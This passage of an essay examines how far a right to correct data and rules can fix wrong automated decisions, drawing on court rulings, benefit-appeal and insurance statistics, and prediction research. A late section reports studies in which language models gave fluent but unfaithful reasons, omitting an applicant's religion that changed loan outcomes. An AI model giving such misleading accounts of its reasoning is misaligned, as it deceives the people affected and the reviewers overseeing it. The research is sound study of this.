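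Whether something counts as data also depends on whose file it is in. A credit score is the agency's conclusion but an input for the lender that buys it. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Suppose Marta's lender buys her score from such an agency. If she could challenge only the lender's data, a reviewer would check only that the lender had copied the score correctly. If she complained to the agency, it would confirm that its own data were correct. Both reviews could be thorough without anyone examining how the agency inferred the score from those data. The *SCHUFA* ruling helps by extending the legal protections for automated decisions to the agency, but someone would still have to review the score itself.

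Even a one-word entry can need interpretation, because someone has to decide what it is supposed to record before anyone can check whether it is true. In *Deldits* (2025), a transgender man with refugee status in Hungary asked the authorities to correct the asylum register, which listed him as female. They refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. The Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on why an authority collected the information. If the register was meant to identify people, the entry appeared to refer to the gender in which he lived. Hungary could ask for reasonable evidence of that gender, but it could not require proof of surgery.

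### Daubert, Joiner and the infant mice

American courts have drawn a similar line for expert witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the Supreme Court had to explain when a judge should stop a jury from hearing a scientific expert. It told judges to focus on whether the expert's method was sound, not on the conclusions it produced. They could consider, for example, whether other scientists could test the method and how often it gave wrong answers.

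In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, argued that his disease was partly due to PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers gave them massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult, had been exposed to much less, and had a different kind of cancer. The trial judge excluded the experts, but an appeals court said the judge had strayed into assessing their conclusions.

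The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It conceded that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another", and said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Nobody had shown that the mouse data were false, and scientists often learn from animal studies. The weakness was in the inference from those mice to this man, and the judge could see it only by looking at the conclusion. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with this part of the ruling. He thought that the experts had used an acceptable method, weighing all the studies together, and that the jury should assess the strength of their conclusions.

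The formula that underrates people with two car loans has the same weakness as the mouse studies. Fitting a formula to past borrowers is a respectable method, and the lender's records are correct. To find the problem, a reviewer has to ask how much those borrowers can reveal about Marta, which the proposal does not allow. *Joiner* suggests that a reviewer could ask this without taking over the decision. The trial judge in that case did not have to know what had caused the electrician's cancer to see that the mouse studies were poor evidence of its cause.

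### When the system reads the file

The line between data and judgment is easier to see at Marta's original lender than it often is, because the lender's system receives a short list of figures and applies a formula to them. A language model can instead read the letters, forms and reports in a file and reach a conclusion without first reducing them to a list of figures.

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit that is available only to people who cannot walk 50 metres. Her doctor writes, "On a good day she can get to the shop, about 100 metres away, but she has had few good days since March." The system refuses her because she can walk 100 metres. She would say the system got a basic fact about her wrong. An engineer might say that the data were perfect, since the system had an exact copy of the letter, and that the model inferred the wrong thing from it.

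In the notation from the first section, the engineer counts the letter as the recorded features x̃ and the misreading as part of the model p̂, so the proposal would exclude her complaint. If a clerk had read the letter and typed "walking distance: 100 metres" into a form, the same misreading would have been part of x̃, and she could at least have disputed the entry. An agency could therefore narrow people's right to challenge its decisions just by replacing the clerk with a language model, even if the model made fewer mistakes.

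The simplest remedy is to make the system list each fact it relies on, with the passage it came from, before it reaches a conclusion. The law could treat this list as data about the person, so she could dispute it like any other record. A reviewer could change a fact on the list, such as "100 metres" to "20 metres", and rerun the decision to check whether the system uses the list.

This would make some misreadings easy to correct. If the list had "200" where the letter had "20 metres", or included epilepsy when the letter ruled it out, anyone who compared the two would see the mistake. The sentence about good days is harder, because whether someone "can" walk a distance she manages a few times a month depends on how the benefit rules define the word. If they require a claimant to be able to do it on most days, the system has made a rule error. If they don't cover this, the reviewer has to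 interpret them.

Some systems also decide what to read. An AI agent might have access to 300 pages of medical records, search them for "walking", and miss a physiotherapist's note about "mobility". Its list of facts would be accurate but would leave out the most important one.

A log of the documents the system opened would help with part of this problem. If the woman had sent in the physiotherapist's note and the system never opened it, a reviewer could treat this as a procedural defect, because officials normally have to consider the evidence people submit. It is harder to fault the system for not searching for a record nobody had mentioned. No system can look up everything, and choosing what to search for is a judgment about what matters. If a search returns someone else's criminal conviction because the names match, that is clearly an input error, whatever led the system to run the search.

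### An arbitrator that asks whether it has understood

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private alternatives to court, has built a similar check into its AI arbitrator. It launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes that both sides agree to have decided on documents alone, without a hearing, and planned to extend it to other disputes in 2026. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and prompts the parties to confirm that the summaries are accurate before it assesses the merits and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can change it before issuing the final award.

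Asking the parties to confirm the summary lets them correct misreadings before the system decides. If a builder's email gives the tiles' arrival date as 3 June and the summary gives it as 3 July, the builder can point out the error without knowing how the system would have used the date. The summary only has to represent each side's case correctly, so the parties can confirm it even if they disagree about what happened or who should win.

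The approach suits construction companies, which tend to have lawyers and know their projects well. A benefit claimant might approve a ten-page summary because she was tired or afraid of delaying her payments, and the agency could later use her approval against her. She might also miss an omission. A fair version would highlight the facts most likely to affect the result and let her correct the summary after the decision, at least if she had no help reviewing it.

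If the system returns to the original documents to decide, it may misread something the parties never had a chance to correct, but if it uses only the summary, it may miss details that seemed unimportant when the parties approved it. It could use both and list any fact it relied on that was missing from the summary, but it would then have to ask the parties to check those facts.

### Sorting the hard cases

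Some complaints are clearly about data and others are clearly about judgment, but how to classify the rest depends on the reviewer's powers, the state of the law or how an organisation has built its system.

| Complaint | Where it falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The letter says 20 metres and the system recorded 200 | Checkable | Anyone can compare the two |
| A search attached a stranger's conviction to the file | Checkable | Identity records can separate the two people |
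| A coding fault changed a score | Checkable | The correct code gives a different number |
| The system never opened a document the claimant submitted | Checkable | A log can show it |
| A formula gives too much weight to a second car loan | Judgment | The complaint is about the prediction itself |
| An examiner undervalued a good answer | Judgment | It takes another expert opinion to say so |
| A contract clause cancelled the debt | Disputed | Checkable once courts agree on the clause |
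| A relative borrowed money using someone's real documents | Disputed | A tribunal can hear witnesses, but a clerk cannot |
| A lender relied on a poor score from a credit agency | Disputed | The score is data to the lender and a judgment to the agency |
| The system treated "on a good day" as "can walk" | Disputed | It depends on how clearly the rules define the words |
| The system did not look for a record nobody had mentioned | Disputed | It depends on whether a rule required the search |

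An agency could settle some of the disputed readings by experiment. It could give the doctor's letter and the benefit rules to ten trained reviewers, without telling them what the system had decided, and ask each of them whether the woman can walk 50 metres. If nine said no, the agency could reasonably treat the system's answer as an error and correct it. If they split five to five, the question would call for judgment, however the agency's software classified it. The experiment would not have helped Ward, because ten reviewers could agree about every document in his file and still not know whether he had let his daughter use his name.

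## How many wrong decisions do checkable grounds reach?

A right to challenge only false records and misapplied rules could fix most wrong decisions if those errors cause most of them, but it would help few people, however well it worked, if most come from bad judgment. Sorting complaints into checkable and uncheckable ones doesn't show how common each kind is. The ideal study would take a random sample of automated decisions, have experts decide each case again, and record what had gone wrong in the ones they changed. An easier substitute is to look at why successful appeals succeeded.

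### Why tribunals overturn disability decisions

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people whose disability or long-term illness makes it hard to get around or to manage everyday tasks such as cooking and washing. A health professional usually assesses the claimant, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides the claim. Someone who disagrees must first ask DWP to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal, which reviews the full merits of the decision.

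DWP records why it loses these appeals. In *Personal Independence Payment*, Davies (2024), a DWP minister, gave Parliament the figures for January 2014 to September 2023. The totals here are sums of the department's rounded counts.

| Year | Decisions overturned | Documents | Oral evidence | Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,500 | 100 (6%) | 1,100 (75%) | 200 (14%) | 100 (4%) |
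| 2015 | 21,900 | 2,000 (9%) | 14,700 (67%) | 2,900 (13%) | 2,300 (10%) |
| 2016 | 42,100 | 6,300 (15%) | 22,900 (54%) | 7,700 (18%) | 5,200 (12%) |
| 2017 | 53,300 | 5,000 (9%) | 26,500 (50%) | 13,600 (26%) | 8,200 (15%) |
| 2018 | 58,200 | 4,400 (8%) | 25,100 (43%) | 21,100 (36%) | 7,600 (13%) |
| 2019 | 60,500 | 2,600 (4%) | 26,200 (43%) | 24,600 (41%) | 7,100 (12%) |
| 2020 | 44,800 | 1,900 (4%) | 11,800 (26%) | 26,100 (58%) | 5,000 (11%) |
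| 2021 | 27,400 | 400 (1%) | 8,800 (32%) | 16,300 (60%) | 1,900 (7%) |
| 2022 | 27,600 | 200 (1%) | 8,800 (32%) | 16,700 (61%) | 1,900 (7%) |
| 2023 (to September) | 31,600 | 300 (1%) | 11,800 (37%) | 17,500 (56%) | 2,000 (6%) |

From 2021 to September 2023, tribunals overturned about 86,600 decisions. In 50,500 of them (58%), the tribunal had substantially the same facts as the official and reached a different conclusion. Oral evidence was the main reason in 29,400 cases (34%) and documents in 900 (1%).

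Documents fit the proposal best. A hospital letter might show that the assessor recorded the wrong diagnosis, which is an input error. Oral evidence is harder to classify. Suppose an assessor's report says that a man cooks for himself, but he tells the tribunal that he only heats ready meals because he keeps dropping pans. He could be correcting a false record, adding a fact the record left out, or disputing what "cooks" should mean. The tribunal also has to decide whether to believe him, and American courts have said that a collection agency need not settle that kind of question.

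The proposal would have reached 1% of the decisions that tribunals overturned in this period if only the documents count as checkable, and 42% if all the oral evidence and the "other" cases count too. The share could be higher still, because when a tribunal corrects an official who misread the legal test, which is a rule error, DWP may well record it as a different conclusion on the same facts.

Some of the decisions that tribunals overturn are not close. This weakens one possible defence of the proposal, that a different conclusion on the same facts only shows that two competent people disagreed about a close case. Benefits and Work's *Astonishing number go from PIP zero to double enhanced* reproduces government figures for the 2023–24 financial year, when tribunals overturned 34,400 PIP decisions. In 4,900 of those (14%), the claimant went from no award to the higher rate of both parts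 of the benefit. The figures don't show how many of these people had brought new evidence.

### How far to trust the PIP figures

People made these decisions. An automated system might copy fewer details wrongly and misjudge more cases, or the reverse, so the proportions of copying errors and misjudgments could be quite different.

The categories are also the department's own. DWP takes the reason from the tribunal's decision notice and records only one per appeal, even if the outcome depended on both a hospital letter and the claimant's own account. Davies warned that the data were unpublished and should be treated with caution. The labels have also changed between releases. The documents category was "new written evidence provided at hearing" in an earlier release, reported by the welfare-rights site rightsnet (2022), and "cogent documentary evidence supplied at the appeal" in the later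 table. A letter that the claimant posted a month before the hearing clearly fits the later label but may not fit the earlier one.

The cases that tribunals hear probably include a higher share of disputes about judgment than wrong decisions do overall. Anyone with an obvious clerical mistake in their file had two earlier chances to get it fixed, first when DWP reconsidered the decision and again between the appeal and the hearing. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, about a third of people whose initial decision DWP had reconsidered went on to appeal. DWP changed its decision before the hearing in 19% of those appeals, and tribunals overturned only 3% of all initial decisions.

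This may also explain part of the trend in the table. rightsnet points out that the share of cases decided on the same facts rose after 2019, when DWP began giving officials more time to contact claimants for further evidence. If those calls settled some disputes about missing evidence, a larger share of the remaining disputes would have been about judgment. The pandemic, which disrupted hearings from 2020, may have contributed too.

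In 2023–24 DWP backed down before the hearing in 25,600 appeals, and tribunals overturned another 34,400 decisions. Even if all 25,600 involved a checkable mistake, which is surely too generous, the proposal would leave out roughly a third of the people who won. This estimate assumes that 56% of the tribunals' reversals rested on substantially the same facts, as in the first nine months of 2023, and were therefore differences of judgment. Those reversals would make up about 19,300 of the 60,000 successful appeals, or 32%, though the proposal would still reach any that involved a misread rule.

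More recent figures give the outcomes of appeals but not the reasons for them. Another minister, Timms (2025), said in *Personal Independence Payment* that claimants won 67% of PIP appeals and that the rate had been stable since 2021. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reported that the rate had fallen to 64% by spring 2026 and that 99,000 benefit appeals were waiting to be heard. A success rate near two-thirds shows that many appellants have a good case, but not whether a narrower review would have helped them.

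### Refusals of treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage lets Americans who are over 65 or disabled get their public health insurance through a private company. Expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, usually needs the company's approval in advance. The company assesses whether the care is medically necessary, which is often a matter of judgment, but it may also refuse because the doctor left out a document.

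Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research nonprofit. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so a little over 9% of all refusals were fully or partly reversed.

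No one challenged the other 3.6 million refusals. Many were presumably right, but if even one in ten was wrong, that would be about 360,000 more mistakes, almost as many as the appeals corrected. The true share could be much higher. When Michigan reviewed its automated fraud findings, people who had never appealed had nearly as good a case as those who had appealed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest insurers reversed 67% of the standard, non-urgent refusals that people appealed. The 2024 figure came from a different source and included all insurers and urgent requests, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that insurers became stricter. The new rules let insurers publish percentages without saying how many appeals they received, so the latest figure for the share of refusals that people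 appeal is still 11.5%.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how many reversals corrected a judgment, because insurers don't have to report the reasons. KFF says a high reversal rate could mean either that the original refusal was wrong or that the request had lacked the necessary paperwork. A right to correct the record would have achieved nearly as much as a full appeal if most of the 380,000 reversals came after someone supplied a missing scan or test result, but very little if most came after a second doctor reviewed the same file. Insurers increasingly use AI in these reviews, but the published figures don't separate AI refusals from those of human staff. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using AI.

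Reversal rates also depend on whether an outsider will review the insurer's decision. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Private plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review, and large insurers there reversed only 43% of appealed refusals in 2025. The health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review may encourage insurers to take the first appeal more seriously. Rates also differ widely between insurers. Among the largest Medicare Advantage companies, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals and Kaiser Permanente 40%. None of these percentages measures the share of refusals that were wrong.

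### When a true record says too little

Suppose Tomasz is 24 and has had one credit card for a year. He has always paid his rent and phone bill on time, but neither appears in his credit report. The report correctly shows one card, no missed payments and a short history. A scoring formula can only give him the same score as everyone else with such a file, some of whom will default. If a lender refuses him, the report contains no error for him to correct.

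Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) measured how much worse credit scores perform for people like him. They used credit records for 50 million Americans and checked whether mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. Using other debts let them include people whose mortgage applications had failed.

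The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen applicant who did not default as safer than a randomly chosen applicant who did. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts in their file and 0.72 for people with one or two. The score therefore ranked the wrong person as safer in 15% of pairs with thicker files and 28% of pairs with thin ones.

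Low-income and minority applicants were more likely to have thin files, and scores were less accurate for both groups. The AUC was 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for everyone else, and 7% lower for minority applicants than for others. Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling would narrow the gap. They built their own models from up to 219 facts about each applicant, trained separate models for each group, and gave small groups more weight. None of this made much difference. Differences in what the files contained, such as the number and variety of accounts and any past defaults, explained about half of the gap.

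The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of these people borrowed from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding data on payday loans didn't narrow the gap. Another possible explanation is that people with unstable incomes are harder to predict, because a lost shift or a broken-down car can make them miss a payment even when their records are accurate.

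In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the differences in approval rates by up to half. Equal precision would require more information about people with thin credit files, which a right to correct existing entries does not provide. Thin files can also persist because people who can't borrow have no way to build the record that would help them borrow later.

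### The Fragile Families Challenge

Adding information has limits too. In 2017 social scientists invited other researchers to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams took part in this Fragile Families Challenge. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, which interviewers had collected between the child's birth and ninth birthday.

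The organisers scored the predictions using R², which is 0 if a model does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 if it is always right. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four facts did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so choosing a different team's model would have made little difference to most families.

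Machine learning has improved since then. In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues returned to the same families in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* and tried to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for the typical outcome the best model barely improved on one that used a single fact. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the teenager's height (R² of about 0.6) and the household's income (0.53).

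Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and have not yet tested some promising newer ones, such as models pretrained on many tables of data. They were also predicting six years ahead from a survey of a few thousand families, whereas a lender has far more past cases and may care only about the next two years. Their results show that a large, accurate file can still be of little use in predicting what will happen to one person. They don't show that lenders are guessing, since credit scores clearly contain useful information.

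### Four teenagers with accurate files

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, had been much better or worse than the best model predicted.

Charles (all the names are pseudonyms) had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. Bella's schoolwork suffered after her father died. The move and the death both happened after the researchers had collected the data. No reviewer, whatever their powers, could have learned of them from the files kept when the children were nine.

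Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had looked after her before school, and her grandparents had let her use their address to get into a better school. Hennessey reported an average of 1.25, lower than the predicted 2.71. At nine she had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of four options, but it did not show that their relationship included physical fights. Someone who had talked to the two girls at the time might have made better predictions. Letting them correct their records would not have helped, because the survey had no question about Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's answer was true.

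Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. In the notation used for Marta's loan, where y is 1 if she repays and 0 if she does not, the average squared error for people with the same features is

average of (y − p̂)² = p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)²

The term p(1 − p) is irreducible error, which arises because people with identical files go on to do different things. The term (p − p̂)² is learning error, which arises because the model's estimate of the group's average is off. More past cases can reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person can reduce irreducible error, but they also give the model more to learn, so learning error may rise.

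When Marta really has two car loans, the lender's estimate is 0.76, but 84% of people like her repay. The irreducible error is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344, and the learning error is (0.84 − 0.76)² = 0.0064. Learning error is less than 5% of the total, but it pushes her estimate below the 0.80 threshold, so she doesn't get the loan. A lender's model can therefore look almost as accurate as possible overall while the lender refuses a whole group of people it should approve.

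### A worked example

The share of wrong decisions that a correction right can reach is only a ceiling, because people also have to complain and win. Imagine an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 10,000 are wrong. "Wrong" here means that a careful person with all the facts available that day would have decided differently, so it doesn't include bad luck of the kind that affected Charles and Bella. To keep things simple, all the mistakes go against the person. (In reality some would favour them, and hardly anyone complains about those.)

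Suppose that 4,000 of the wrong decisions have a checkable error and the other 6,000 are errors of judgment. If one in five people with a checkable error complains, that makes 800 complaints. If four in five of those succeed, the agency corrects 640 decisions:

0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064

That is 6.4% of all the wrong decisions. These numbers are invented but not extreme. The 40% is close to the most generous reading of the recent PIP figures, and the one in five who complain is higher than the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal. The success rate is about the same as in the government's 2012 study of credit reports, in which a researcher helped the participants.

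| Scenario | Errors that are checkable | People with one who complain | Complaints that succeed | Corrected, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 20% | 80% | 640 |
| Twice as many errors are checkable | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1,280 |
| Only 1% are, as on the strictest PIP reading | 1% | 20% | 80% | 16 |
| People complain as often as in Medicare Advantage | 40% | 11.5% | 80% | 368 |
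| Everyone with a checkable error complains | 40% | 100% | 80% | 3,200 |
| Every complaint succeeds | 40% | 20% | 100% | 800 |
| One complaint in ten succeeds | 40% | 20% | 10% | 80 |
| Everyone complains and everyone wins | 40% | 100% | 100% | 4,000 |

Because the calculation multiplies the three shares, doubling any of them doubles the result. The complaint rate could rise the most, to five times its current level. The success rate could rise by only a quarter, though it could fall a long way if reviewers stopped reading the evidence, as some people accuse the credit bureaus of doing. Publicity, help and diligence could correct at most 4,000 of the 10,000 wrong decisions in this example, because only that many involve checkable errors.

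An agency can also correct errors that nobody has complained about. Suppose that half of the 4,000 checkable errors come from one coding fault, and that the first successful complaint leads the agency to find and fix all 2,000. If people with the other 2,000 errors complain and succeed at the original rates, they get another 320 corrected, for a total of 2,320, more than three and a half times as many as before. HMRC did something similar when it ran its payroll check on every open Child Benefit case.

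Letting people contest judgment as well would increase the number of wrong decisions that could be corrected, but by itself it might increase the number actually corrected by less. If one in five of the 6,000 people whose decisions contained an error of judgment complained and half of them won, the agency would correct another 600 decisions, bringing the total from 640 to 1,240, or 12.4% of the wrong decisions.

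Some people who were correctly refused would complain too, and reviewers who can replace the agency's judgment will sometimes overturn a correct refusal. If 3,000 of these people complained, reviewers would have to wrongly reverse one in five of their refusals to create as many mistakes as they had corrected. Even then, the two kinds of mistake might not be equally serious. A lender can lose most of a €12,000 loan if the borrower defaults, but only the interest if it refuses someone who would have repaid. Wrongly denying someone a disability benefit may harm them far more than paying someone who narrowly fails to qualify harms the government.

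## What changes when reviewers cannot follow the reasoning?

The imaginary agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 10,000 of them wrong. Of those, 4,000 contain a checkable error and the other 6,000 are errors of judgment. Suppose the agency buys a much better system, which makes 500 errors of judgment a year but works from the same flawed records. Wrong decisions fall to 4,500, and the share that people could challenge on checkable grounds rises from 40% to 89% (4,000 ÷ 4,500).

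On these figures, a narrow right of review covers more of the mistakes as systems improve. But the change comes entirely from the system. If one in five people with a checkable error still complains, and four in five of those win, the agency corrects 640 decisions, exactly as many as before. The 89% could also be badly wrong:

| Scenario | Checkable errors | Errors of judgment | Share that is checkable |
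|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Better judgment, same records | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| Better judgment, and the system catches nine in ten of the checkable errors | 400 | 500 | 44% |
| Better judgment, plus one fault that affects 4,000 more people | 4,000 | 4,500 | 47% |

The third row describes an improvement, though it weakens the case for the 89% figure. A system that reasons well might notice that two car loans of €600 a month look like the same loan, and ask Marta about it before deciding. She has fewer errors to correct when the system is better at this.

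The last row is more worrying. The 500 errors in the second row are scattered, but a system applies the same reasoning to everyone. If it counts a harmless pattern against people, it may wrongly refuse thousands of them. Any complaint they made on checkable grounds would fail, because their data were true, the model was the approved version, and the system had full authority to decide. An agency that learned about its mistakes only from successful complaints would conclude that all its mistakes were checkable.

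### When reviewers overrule a better system

The competence argument gets stronger as the system's judgment improves. Suppose the new system judges 99.5% of cases correctly, an excellent reviewer judges 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100,000 cases they will disagree about 5,450. The system will be right in 4,975 of those and the reviewer in 475. The reviewer would spot most of the system's 500 errors, but could not tell them apart from ten times as many correct decisions. The reviewer would be right in a larger share of disagreements if people with good cases were more likely to complain, but that share would have to rise a great deal before the reviewer was right more often than the system.

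*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. At first the researchers thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, each disagreement turned out to come from a subtle error in the specialist's own solution.

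If the first marking had been final, the experts would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. They avoided this because they could redo the physics calculations. An official who disagrees with an estimate of Marta's chance of repaying has no comparable calculation to redo. The comparison would also have missed any mistake that Astra and the specialist both made, because their shared answer would have looked correct.

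At bail hearings in one US city, an algorithm estimated how likely each defendant was to break the rules before trial and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. On average, the misconduct rate among the people each judge released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the researchers would expect if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

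*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that about 90% of judges deciding whether to release defendants did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The weaker judges became less willing to release people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a violent felony while on release. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently by considering relevant facts that it did not use, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem. A right to have a judge reconsider the prediction would therefore help if the case went to one of these judges. The two groups had similar experience and politics, so it would have been hard to identify the better judges without years of data on outcomes.

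Algorithms aren't always better than judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a field trial of another bail tool whose recommendations, on their own, would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did. Whether deference makes sense depends on the particular system, so an agency can't justify it by showing that AI in general has improved.

People often fail to benefit from a system that judges better than they do. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true. Participants saw the verdict of a supposed lie detector, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They followed the more accurate version more, but they departed more from confident verdicts, especially accusations of lying.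 Their involvement either made the results worse or had no effect. Loconte and colleagues think people overrated their own ability to spot lies and were reluctant to accuse anyone. That reluctance may be admirable in someone reviewing a fraud finding, but it would help liars as well as honest claimants.

A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments also found, across many tasks, that adding a person improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that four writers in the medical journal JAMA used this analysis to argue that doctors who supervise AI may soon harm patients. They concede that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in AI companies. The people in these experiments typically worked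 on every case, whereas people in a review system would look only at contested decisions.

Part of the problem may be the way reviewers receive the system's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements using ten datasets. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was right, the second arrangement reached the right answer 10.4 percentage points more often, because people who had already made up their minds seldom accepted correct advice that contradicted them, while independent tiebreakers tended to side with it. But the second arrangement was no better at filtering out the AI's mistakes, so it would protect the system's correct refusals without helping the 500 people the system had misjudged.

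### When the system picks its own evidence

The 89% also depends on the checkable part of a decision staying checkable. Misread documents already make that doubtful, and so do systems that search for their own evidence. One of the physics problems gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the correct starting data, but the model used different data from a paper on the subject. It didn't make this mistake without web access.

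Anyone could spot that error by comparing the solution with the question, but when an agent investigates a benefit claim, nobody has written down in advance which evidence it should use. On another problem, which had four dimensions, two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas meant for five. The source was genuine and the formulas were correct for five dimensions, so only a reviewer who knew some physics would have noticed. A benefits system could similarly apply last year's rule to this year's claim. The proposal would allow a challenge to that, but someone would first have to recognise that the rule was the wrong one.

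### Good reasons for opposite answers

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might hope to follow that account instead of the underlying calculations. It usually reads well. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether these accounts mention everything that affects a decision. They gave seven models, released in 2025, thousands of job, loan and university applications in pairs that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or how formally they wrote.

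Two loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. In the refusal, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable. In the approval, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either decision. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

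That is the kind of shared fault listed in the last row of the table. If 10,000 people applied without the favoured sentence, about 370 would be refused loans that they would have got with it. Each would receive a letter about their debts, with correct figures. Few people would call this effect fair, but Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of this sort, whether or not it is unfair.

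Other research supports this, though it is less clear whether the problem is growing. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length give more faithful accounts of their reasoning than other models, but still leave out important influences. In one set of tests, such models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes early evidence that larger models' accounts are less faithful, and later work suggesting that training and task difficulty matter more than size. A model probably reveals more of its reasoning when it has to work through a hard problem in writing than when it could have answered immediately.

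Misleading reasons do more damage to some kinds of review than to others. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that courts can check whether an agency compiled a record and gave reasons, and sometimes how good the reasons were, but can't evaluate whether a key scientific conclusion was sound. A court that made only these checks might well have upheld both of Claude's loan decisions. A court that followed Judge Leventhal and sent back decisions with gaps in their reasoning would also be misled, because a fluent model rarely leaves an obvious gap.

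A rerun does not rely on the system's explanation, so in this respect unfaithful reasons are less of a problem for the proposal than for a review of reasoning. Marta still has to know which fact to dispute, though, and a false explanation could lead her to dispute the wrong one. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations of a model give only weak grounds for contesting a decision anyway. At best, they help show that the model would misjudge someone with similar features, which doesn't prove that it misjudged Marta.

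### True data and the wrong aim

A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many crimes never reach the police, so developers usually train and test risk tools on rearrests or new convictions instead. *Man and machine* warns that the gap between recorded and actual crime can vary with local police resources.

Suppose that 10% of the people on release in each of two districts commit a crime within a year. Police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a fifth of those in the second, so the rearrest rates are 5% and 2%. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people in the first district as two and a half times as risky, although people in both commit crimes at the same rate. Someone in the first district who is denied bail could check every arrest on her record, the version of the model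 and the law that authorises it, and find nothing wrong.

A person might be able to contest a rule error if the law said "reoffending" and the developers had chosen "rearrest", since a reviewer could compare the two words. That works only when someone has written down the aim. A language model can pick up an aim from its training that nobody chose. If a lender trained one on its loan officers' past decisions, the model might learn to find the applicants the officers would have liked, and this aim would not appear in the code. The lender's instructions could still be to approve people who will repay, and a reviewer who compared them with the policy would find that they matched.

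### Child-abuse calls with the wrong score

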